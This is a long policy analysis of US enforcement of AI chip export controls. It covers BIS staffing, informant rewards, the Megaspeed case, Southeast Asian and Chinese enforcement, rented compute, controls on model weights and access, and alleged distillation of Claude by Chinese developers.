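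Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick argued that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, as Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reported. The request was for 290 agents and 23 support specialists for nearly $152 million, or about $485,000 per position. Total penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. But a single settlement, with the design software company Cadence, supplied $95 million of the $108 million in civil penalties for 2025, and the Applied Materials fine was more than twice that year's civil total. The chip shipments that new agents might stop are a better reason to hire them than fines, which are too uneven to fund salaries reliably. Fines also come mainly from solvent companies, so an agency that had to fund itself from them would have a reason to neglect smugglers without assets.

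Poor workforce planning may constrain BIS as well as money. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that BIS grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024 without a long-term workforce plan. BIS works out its staffing needs one budget at a time, which leaves it poorly prepared to more than double its enforcement unit.

### Paying informants

Many people have to know about a large diversion scheme. Someone repacks the servers, someone else signs the lease on a half-empty data center, and an accountant sees where the money comes from. A reward could persuade one of them to report it.

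The main proposal in Congress is the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in April 2025. It would set up a program at BIS to pay informants 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information, modeled on the Securities and Exchange Commission's program for reporting financial fraud. On a fine the size of Applied Materials', the reward would be between $25 million and $76 million.

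Whistleblower rewards appear cheap compared with inspections, since the government pays only after it has collected a fine. They also help where inspections are weakest, because people who built a replica server know it is fake even if it fools an auditor. By raising the chance of getting caught, rewards would also make existing fines more effective.

Tying informants' rewards to fines has three problems. A shell company with no assets may never pay its fine, in which case the informant gets nothing, however many chips the tip helped to stop. Cases take years, and an informant such as a warehouse worker in Malaysia might be out of work while waiting. An employee in China could also face prosecution there for helping American investigators. Paying part of the reward early, based on the value of the chips recovered, would help with the first two problems.

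BIS already has more leads than it can follow up, so a reward program without more investigators would mostly add to the backlog. With more investigators, it is probably the best value of the enforcement proposals, though the evidence comes from financial fraud. Singapore's anonymous informant apparently needed no reward, but one tip is little evidence of how many others a reward might produce.

### Megaspeed as a test of speed

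Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, was Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It recorded $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to The Business Times' *US DOJ sends subpoenas to Nvidia for help in chip smuggling probes*, though that figure does not show how much was delivered. Its case is a good test of how fast the United States can act, because investigators noticed the company early.

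| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | The Commerce Department opens an investigation |
| February 2025 | Singapore opens its own |
| May 2025 | Commerce asks Nvidia for sales records |
| June 2025 | BIS agents and Singaporean police visit Megaspeed, and Nvidia puts it on a "no sell" list |
| By September 2025 | The Justice Department takes the lead |
| November 2025 | Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary imports 17,544 more Blackwell chips |
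| November 23, 2026 | BIS adds Megaspeed and six related companies to the Entity List |

The listing came 17 months after the visit and between 23 and 35 months after the investigation began. The Business Times' *How did Nvidia omit and deflect on Megaspeed for a year?* reports that during this delay, in November 2025, enough chips for about 244 racks arrived as part of shipments worth $787 million from one of Nvidia's assembly partners. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, indicated in testimony that the company may not have told such partners about its sales block. An Entity List entry would have been public and would have bound every supplier. It would not have helped with chips that Megaspeed already had, although *US blacklists Megaspeed* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that listed companies also struggle to get spare parts and updates.

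An Entity List decision requires reasonable cause, not proof of a crime, so a slow criminal investigation does not explain the delay. Investigators sometimes hold back a listing to avoid alerting a suspect, but Megaspeed had known of their interest since June 2025. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that four departments had wanted the listing for months but that "commerce has the pen". His account suggests that a majority on the listing committee does little to speed up a listing if the department that publishes it is in no hurry.

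*The New York Times* reported that Commerce's investigation stalled after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in, according to Stanciuc's *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (2026). Teter did speak to Kessler in late summer 2025, and the Justice Department took over after that call. This sequence does not show that the call caused the transfer, and moving the case to criminal prosecutors could equally mean that officials were taking it more seriously. House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department.

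The other explanation is diplomacy. Commerce added nobody to the Entity List between October 2025 and the Megaspeed decision, according to CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal*. Reuters had reported in June 2026 that the government was holding back listings of more than 100 companies, including DeepSeek, to avoid raising tensions with China. This explanation has more support because it accounts for the whole gap in listings, not just for one company. The Megaspeed decision came about two weeks after the case became a public scandal.

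As of December 5, 2026, Megaspeed faced no criminal charges. The company denies wrongdoing and says it complies with US export controls. Prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a target, and such investigations can end without charges, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*.

Another listed company, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba. A source told Reuters that Apex prepaid around $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies to rent computing power and took some of their assets as security. The Straits Times' *Alibaba disputes US blacklisting of Singapore subsidiary over chip rerouting risks* reports that Alibaba called the listing "erroneous", saying Apex had never diverted restricted chips. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that Apex was or could become involved in diversion, but the findings behind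 this are unclear, according to Hindustan Times' *US blacklists Alibaba's Singapore subsidiary over suspected AI chip smuggling links*. Financing a data center and renting its chips is not smuggling, and Washington had allowed such rentals for years. Without the findings, outsiders can't tell whether Commerce has evidence against Apex or only against its business partner.

### Singapore

Singapore's courts can try people whom American courts can't easily reach, but only for breaking Singaporean law. "We do not enforce America's export controls," Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said the day after the listing, according to The Straits Times' *S'pore working with US on chip export enforcement as Megaspeed probe continues*. He added that Singapore did not want companies to use it to evade those controls. Prosecuting fraud protects the reputation for honest business that Singapore needs as a trading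 hub, without restricting the easy transit it also depends on.

Lying to a supplier about where servers are going is fraud, but there may be no fraud if the supplier's own staff know the destination. Prosecutors also need evidence from abroad. The companies under investigation had sent servers through Singapore to Malaysia without bringing them into the Singaporean market, so the police had to check their declarations against foreign records.

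Singapore's police had trouble getting the records they needed. The Straits Times' *Police probe into Alice Huang found insufficient evidence of offences* reports that Super Micro gave Singapore "limited cooperation" and that the police repeatedly asked the Justice Department and the FBI for help from September 2025 onward. Singapore's home affairs ministry says it received little help. In February 2026, the police concluded that they lacked the evidence to show that a former Megaspeed executive had made false declarations about server purchases. They are still investigating Megaspeed and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the investigations began.

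American officials often ask other governments to do more, but Washington was apparently the slow partner here. Wong says the two countries are now working out how to share information and let the United States "do its own enforcement". A standing arrangement for inspections would help far more than another promise to cooperate.

### Malaysia

Malaysia wants data centers and wants to trade with both the United States and China. It has resisted American rules that single it out. In early July 2025, its government pressed Washington over a draft rule to control AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, and the Trump administration shelved the draft. Malaysia objects partly on principle, as it does with sanctions, where its ministers have said they recognize only those of the United Nations. It also objects for commercial reasons, because the November 2026 licensing rules favor American cloud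 companies over Malaysian ones.

Later that month, Malaysia began requiring anyone exporting or transshipping high-performance AI chips of American origin to notify the authorities at least 30 days in advance and obtain a permit under its Strategic Trade Act. The timing suggests that the government hoped to make an American rule unnecessary, but BIS imposed country licenses about 16 months later.

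Before the permit requirement, a reseller who sent a server to China could break American law without breaking any Malaysian rule specific to AI chips. Malaysian customs officers now have their own legal grounds to stop such a shipment. But smugglers who mislabel servers, as in the Kuala Lumpur airport case, don't apply for permits, so enforcement still depends on how often officers physically inspect shipments.

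An export permit requirement also has no effect on chips that stay in a data center in Johor and serve customers in Beijing. Malaysia's new rules requiring data centers to disclose their chip imports and power use could help more, but they would need to cover tenants as well to show who is using the chips. Malaysia has less reason to ask about tenants, because renting computing power to Chinese companies is legitimate business there.

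### China

China does not enforce American export controls, but it sometimes blocks the same chips because its government wants companies to buy domestic processors and worries about depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. In September 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. The next month, the newspaper reported that customs officers were checking shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips.

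This guidance can matter more than an American license. Three months after BIS eased its policy on H200s, Lutnick told senators that none had been sold to China. The guidance was one reason, and strict American conditions were another.

Chinese customs is an unreliable barrier to smuggling. China's own statistics include billions of dollars of server imports from Malaysia, so its officers had a chance to inspect any restricted machines among them. Beijing can tighten checks when Huawei needs customers and relax them when developers run short of chips. American officials have no influence over that choice, and a sudden drop in smuggling may reflect Chinese industrial policy rather than better enforcement.

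Beijing also objects to the enforcement itself. After the joint statement on Megaspeed, a foreign ministry spokesperson accused the United States of abusing export controls and interfering in China's trade with other countries, according to UA.News' *US confirms investigation into Singapore cloud company Megaspeed*. The spokesperson said China would take the measures necessary to protect its interests. One strong measure it could use is its restrictions on rare earth exports, which are suspended only while the trade truce lasts. The analyst in CyberScoop urged the administration to keep prosecutions out of its bargaining with Beijing. Prosecutors have continued to bring chip cases during the truce, but additions to the Entity List stopped for more than a year.

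## How far border control works for digital goods and services

Customs officers can inspect a shipment of servers, but rental contracts, model files and chatbot answers do not pass through customs. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes export controls as one of the few tools that can prevent a dangerous buildup of computing power, because they operate at the border. This is true only if users need to have the hardware, and AI chips, unlike missiles, can also be accessed remotely, as the researcher Lennart Heim pointed out in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*.

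### Chips, rentals, weights and outputs compared

A government may want to keep four things on its side of a boundary: chips, rented compute, model weights and model outputs (the text, code and other answers a model returns). Each helps produce the next, so a developer that can't get chips may rent compute, and one that can't rent enough may copy the outputs of someone else's model.

| | Can anyone count it? | Can anyone see it cross? | Can a supplier refuse one user and serve another? | Can a government take it back? |
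|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Yes, by serial number | Yes, if an officer opens the box | Yes, until the sale | Rarely |
| Rented compute | Yes, from the provider's records | Only the provider can | Yes, if the provider knows who the user is | Future use, but not finished work |
| Model weights | No, because anyone with a copy can make more | Hardly, because a transfer looks like any other large file | Only while the developer controls every copy | No |
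| Model outputs | Yes, from the provider's logs | Only the provider can | Partly, because fraudulent accounts can pass for real ones | Future answers, but not past ones |

Services are easier to count than goods. Cloud providers bill for chip-hours and model developers log requests, so both know their totals better than BIS knows how many H100s are in Malaysia. Model weights are the exception, because someone can copy the file without removing the original.

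Access is hardest to withdraw when chips have been sold. Avellar and Grunewald note that nobody can easily track or reclaim diverted compute, and a lawful buyer also keeps its hardware if relations with Washington worsen. Suppose one Chinese company buys 1,000 H100s and another rents 1,000 for five years, and the United States cuts off both after six months. The buyer still has all its chips, while the renter loses 90% of the computing it was counting on and keeps only what it made in the first six months.

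Border controls therefore suit chips until they are sold. For rented compute and outputs, the provider has to enforce controls for as long as the service lasts. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) describes restrictions on remote access as a shift from blocking individual shipments to managing the accumulation and use of compute over time. Neither approach suits model weights once a copy has left the developer.

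### Nuclear safeguards and the undeclared site

The closest precedent for tracking chips is the system for tracking nuclear material. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) calls the October 2022 chip controls the beginnings of a non-proliferation regime. It proposes an agreement modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty that would let countries buy large numbers of chips if they accepted verifiable rules for handling them.

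Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections by the IAEA. For the first two decades, a state declared its nuclear material and where it kept it, and inspectors measured the material and compared it with the accounts. Iraq passed these inspections while running an undeclared enrichment program. Inspectors regularly checked reactor fuel at its Tuwaitha research center, but they had no routine right to look in the other buildings there, where Iraqi scientists worked on enriching uranium, or at the undeclared plant Iraq built at Tarmiya. After the Gulf War of 1991, a UN Security Council resolution gave inspectors far wider access, and they uncovered the program within months.

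The IAEA concluded that it could check whether states' declarations were correct but not whether they were complete. To address this, its 1997 Model Additional Protocol requires states that accept it to report on more of the supply chain, including uranium mines and the manufacture and export of enrichment equipment. It also lets inspectors visit any building on a nuclear site, sometimes with only two hours' notice, and wipe surfaces for microscopic particles, which may reveal enrichment even after the equipment has been removed.

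An export inspector who checks servers against the owner's inventory can miss any that the owner left out, just as the IAEA before 1991 could miss nuclear material that states hadn't declared. The IAEA's remedy, reporting on the whole supply chain, would work well for chips because so few companies make them and a registry could start from their production records.

The other two remedies transfer less well. States consented to inspections when they accepted the Additional Protocol, whereas BIS needs a foreign government's or company's cooperation for each visit. Unlike nuclear material, chips leave no particles for inspectors to detect. A hidden data center draws a lot of power, but so do factories and ordinary data centers. Inspectors would also have to check whether someone in another country was using a declared data center over the internet, a problem nuclear inspectors never had with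 reactors.

### The case for renting instead of selling

In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued that governments can control rented compute more precisely than hardware. They consider chip controls necessarily blunt. A handful of advanced chips in China would not be a strategic concern, but a buyer can combine many small purchases into a large cluster. The United States could neither see nor undo this, so it has to refuse small purchases too. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) makes the related point that chip controls have to be broader than they otherwise would because they target who has the chips rather than what the chips do.

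Cloud customers have computing power only while they rent it. The provider already knows how much each customer uses, so it can restrict the heaviest users, tighten the limit later or end the service. Egan and Heim therefore recommended monitoring and targeted restrictions, and opposed a blanket ban on Chinese cloud customers. They expected American companies to lose business under a ban while China developed its own chips or found access elsewhere.

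RAND's *America Should Rent, Not Sell, AI Chips to China* (2025) argued that the United States should keep its chips and rent out their computing power. President Trump had just announced that Nvidia would pay the government 15% of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Under this proposal, American companies would earn money from selling chips to cloud providers and again from renting them out. Washington could also negotiate at each rental renewal, whereas a buyer replaces its chips only every three or four years. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* also favors renting out chips in American data centers.

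This is a strong argument for renting chips to Chinese companies rather than selling them, but a government could also block both. To argue against blocking both, supporters of renting have to predict that it would speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. That prediction is plausible, but Beijing was already pressing companies to buy domestic chips while they could still freely rent American ones.

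The argument also depends on where the chips are. RAND was considering American providers such as Amazon and Microsoft, but Chinese developers have mostly rented in Southeast Asia, often from non-American operators. Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, thinks they probably prefer this because Washington can collect intelligence more easily inside the United States. If so, the features that make American data centers useful for control also deter the customers the policy targets. The November 2026 rule leaves out domestic data centers, which pushes Chinese customers toward them, whether or not BIS intended that.

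### What a cutoff can't undo

An order to stop a training run has to reach the provider before the run ends, because the provider can't recall a trained model. DeepSeek's technical report on V3 puts training at 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the company's 2,048 H800s. A government would have had less than two months to notice the run, decide that it was a threat and order the provider to stop it. The grace period that BIS gave existing operators in November was 90 days, about one and a half times as long as the V3 run.

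A cutoff does more damage to a company that runs models for the public, because it needs chips every day. But that company can move its finished weights to chips in China, including the H20s it bought legally. The threat of a cutoff is most effective against the largest training runs, which last for months and need more chips than a developer can quickly find elsewhere.

Tan doubts that individual rentals matter much, citing INF Tech, a Shanghai startup that reportedly used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tan thinks this is enough to adapt an advanced model but far too little to train a new one. That underestimates the cluster. If the chips were B200s, their total processing performance was about 83 million, more than two and a half times that of the chips DeepSeek used to train V3. The cluster would still be small for the largest models of 2026.

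RAND and Tan also disagree about how often the United States could use its leverage. RAND expects a new opportunity at every renewal. Tan argues that Washington can use it only once, because a general cutoff would lead China to invest even more in its own chips. Both can be right, because a government can threaten individual customers repeatedly even if it can surprise a whole industry only once. Renewals may also be rarer than RAND assumed, since many of the Southeast Asian contracts run for five to seven years, longer than the three or four years before a buyer replaces its chips.

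The other difficulty is identifying who a tenant is really working for. An officer who suspects a false label can open the crate, but a provider has no equivalent test. Rental therefore makes it easier to enforce a decision about a user but harder to be sure that the decision concerns the right user.

### From a guarded perimeter to checking every request

Computer security has gone through a similar change. Companies used to put a firewall around the office network and largely trusted anyone inside it. This worked badly once employees connected from home and companies moved data to outside servers. It also let attackers who stole one password move freely behind the firewall. In 2010, John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, popularized the name "zero trust" for the alternative, in which users are not trusted just because they are inside the network. Google rebuilt its network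 along similar lines after hackers broke into it in 2009.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology set out the principles of zero trust in *Zero Trust Architecture* (2020). A system should not trust users because of their location, even if they are inside the company's building. When someone requests a file or program, the system checks who is asking, from which device and under what conditions before granting access to that resource for that session only. It keeps checking during the session and can withdraw access if something changes.

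Much of this applies to rented compute. The old chip rules treated Malaysia as safe because it was not China, which is like trusting a computer because it is plugged in at the office. A provider following zero-trust principles would check each tenant regardless of location, give it only the chips it had shown it needed, and check again when its owners or use changed. The customer requirements in the November rule partly do this, but they mostly apply when a supplier ships new chips, not each time a tenant logs in.

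The comparison is limited because an employer knows its staff and issues their credentials, while a cloud provider has to judge strangers by the documents they provide. A provider using zero trust can confirm that the same authorized customer has returned, but not whether that customer is training a model for someone else.

It also doesn't work for an ordinary chip that someone has already bought, because the owner doesn't need permission to use it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests that because chips, unlike uranium, are designed, their makers could build them to need periodic reauthorization and to lock themselves if anyone tampers with them. This would give hardware the main advantage of a rental, which is that access can be withdrawn. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* warns that attackers could also exploit a remote shutdown mechanism, and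 recommends such measures only if the expected harm from AI is extremely high.

### Encryption and the control on model weights

The United States tried to control exports of encryption software before it tried to control model weights. In the early 1990s, it classed strong encryption software as a munition, and companies could easily export only weakened products, typically with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, few enough for a computer to try them all. In 1995, a French researcher, Damien Doligez, broke one such key in about eight days using spare computing time on other people's machines.

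Strong encryption spread abroad despite US export controls. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released the encryption program PGP in 1991, and copies soon appeared on computers overseas. The US government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case without charges. The controls did not cover printed books, so supporters published PGP's source code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption software from published mathematics. In 1999, Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The Commerce Department lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

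The controls did delay strong encryption in ordinary products, and the weakened versions stayed in use long after the rules had gone. In 2015, researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into falling back on "export-grade" keys.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 created the first US export control specifically for model weights, under entry 4E091 of the EAR. The control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 operations and exempted published weights. According to Holland & Knight, BIS removed the unenforced entry in November 2026, along with a related provision that had extended the control to some models trained abroad.

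Model weights are as easy to copy as encryption software, and one leaked copy is enough to defeat a border control. But weights are much harder to recreate. A competent programmer could write an encryption program at home, while training a leading model takes thousands of chips, so chip controls also help protect the value of secret weights. A developer can keep its weights secret for years by storing them only on its own servers. This depends mainly on computer security, because an export license requirement is unlikely to stop a thief.

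A license requirement would have mattered more for lawful transfers, such as an American company placing its model in a foreign data center. The rule reasonably exempted published weights, because no licensing office can recall a file that anyone can download. A license requirement also could not have stopped Chinese developers from publishing their own weights, as DeepSeek did with V3. Removing entry 4E091 therefore gave up little practical control, although the government lost a ready-made way to penalize a company that carelessly sent a secret model abroad.

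### An attempt to restrict access to a model

A person in another country can benefit from American AI chips by sending a question to a model that runs on them and receiving the answer, without buying or renting a chip or obtaining the model's weights. The US government tried to control this kind of access in June 2026.

On June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government had reportedly heard that researchers could bypass the safeguards and use the models to find and exploit unknown software flaws. The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, Kahn (2026) reported in *Fortune*. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it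 disabled both models for everyone, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters.

Two weeks later, Commerce exempted a group of trusted partners and their foreign employees from the requirement for Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. By then, a customer with employees in Canada had sued to overturn the order. Mayer Brown called Commerce's treatment of model access as an export novel, since BIS had long advised that using software remotely was not an export.

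The order showed how fast a provider can withdraw a service. Anthropic cut off users worldwide within hours, which no export authority could do with chips. But the company could not separate permitted from forbidden users at short notice. The exemption for trusted partners worked better because the government and the company had decided in advance who those partners were. Selective control of outputs may therefore be feasible for a few hundred known organizations, but it is much harder for a service that anyone with a payment card can join.

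### Distillation

Anthropic does not offer its Claude models in China, yet Chinese developers have allegedly used them on a large scale for distillation (training one model on another's answers). In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The figures in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, are far higher:

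| Developer | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Over 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | Over 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | Over 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

The total is about 190 million exchanges. Ranking the companies by their totals is misleading because the periods differ so much in length, and DeepSeek's daily rate was more than three times Moonshot's. The increase since February may partly reflect better detection. Not every exchange became training data. Anthropic says Moonshot passed some of its own customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's, and that Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already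 collected.

The Chinese side rejects the accusations. Moonshot credits Kimi K3's performance to original changes in the model's architecture. NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says* reports that Moonshot declined to comment on the September report and that DeepSeek and Xiaomi did not respond. The Straits Times' *China says US accusations of AI theft are ‘groundless’* reports that China's commerce ministry called similar accusations by US security agencies "groundless" and a pretext for an industrial monopoly. In an earlier statement, the ministry also argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to the summary in CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*.

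Anthropic competes with these companies and has long supported export controls, and outsiders can't check its attributions against the underlying logs. However, according to The Business Times, the person who told Reuters about Moonshot's delays also said that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models as Anthropic's and OpenAI's became harder to use. If that person is right, Moonshot relies on distillation more than its public statement suggests. This account supports the claim that distillation is happening, but it doesn't confirm any particular number of exchanges.

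How much distillation helps a company get around a limit on compute depends on the stage of training. If each of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges contained 2,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), they would total about 300 billion tokens, or 2% of the 14.8 trillion on which DeepSeek trained V3. That is too little text to replace the initial training that gives a model its basic abilities, but it can improve a finished model with little compute. At the rate DeepSeek reported for V3, processing 300 billion tokens takes about 54,000 chip-hours. A Chinese company could do that in three days on 757 H100s, the most it can rent abroad without a license. If the exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, it would take about 15 days.

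*Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) reports that Anthropic argues distillation is a reason to keep the chip controls, because extracting capabilities at scale still requires advanced chips. The calculation supports this only in part. A developer needs many chips to build a model but can then do much of the work of improving it on a small cluster. Distillation therefore makes compute below the legal threshold more valuable, and a government that limits chips and rentals but ignores model outputs will overestimate how far behind a restricted developer is.

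Uren (2026), in *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem*, doubts that the United States can stop distillation. Distillation is a by-product of a gray market that sells access to American models to students, programmers and hobbyists in China, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. Uren thinks the June order would probably have worked, but only because it shut out everyone. Later reports of delays at Moonshot and Z.ai suggest that Uren is too pessimistic, and that a provider can make distillation slower and more expensive without closing its service.

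But a provider can protect only its own models. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber capabilities from Fable and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model, because Zhipu's staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. Moonshot's reported move to Google's and Meta's models fits this pattern. A restricted developer needs only one capable model with weak protection, so stricter checks at one company partly shift the problem to the others. If a model's weights are public, a developer can run the model on its own chips, and no provider can refuse its requests.
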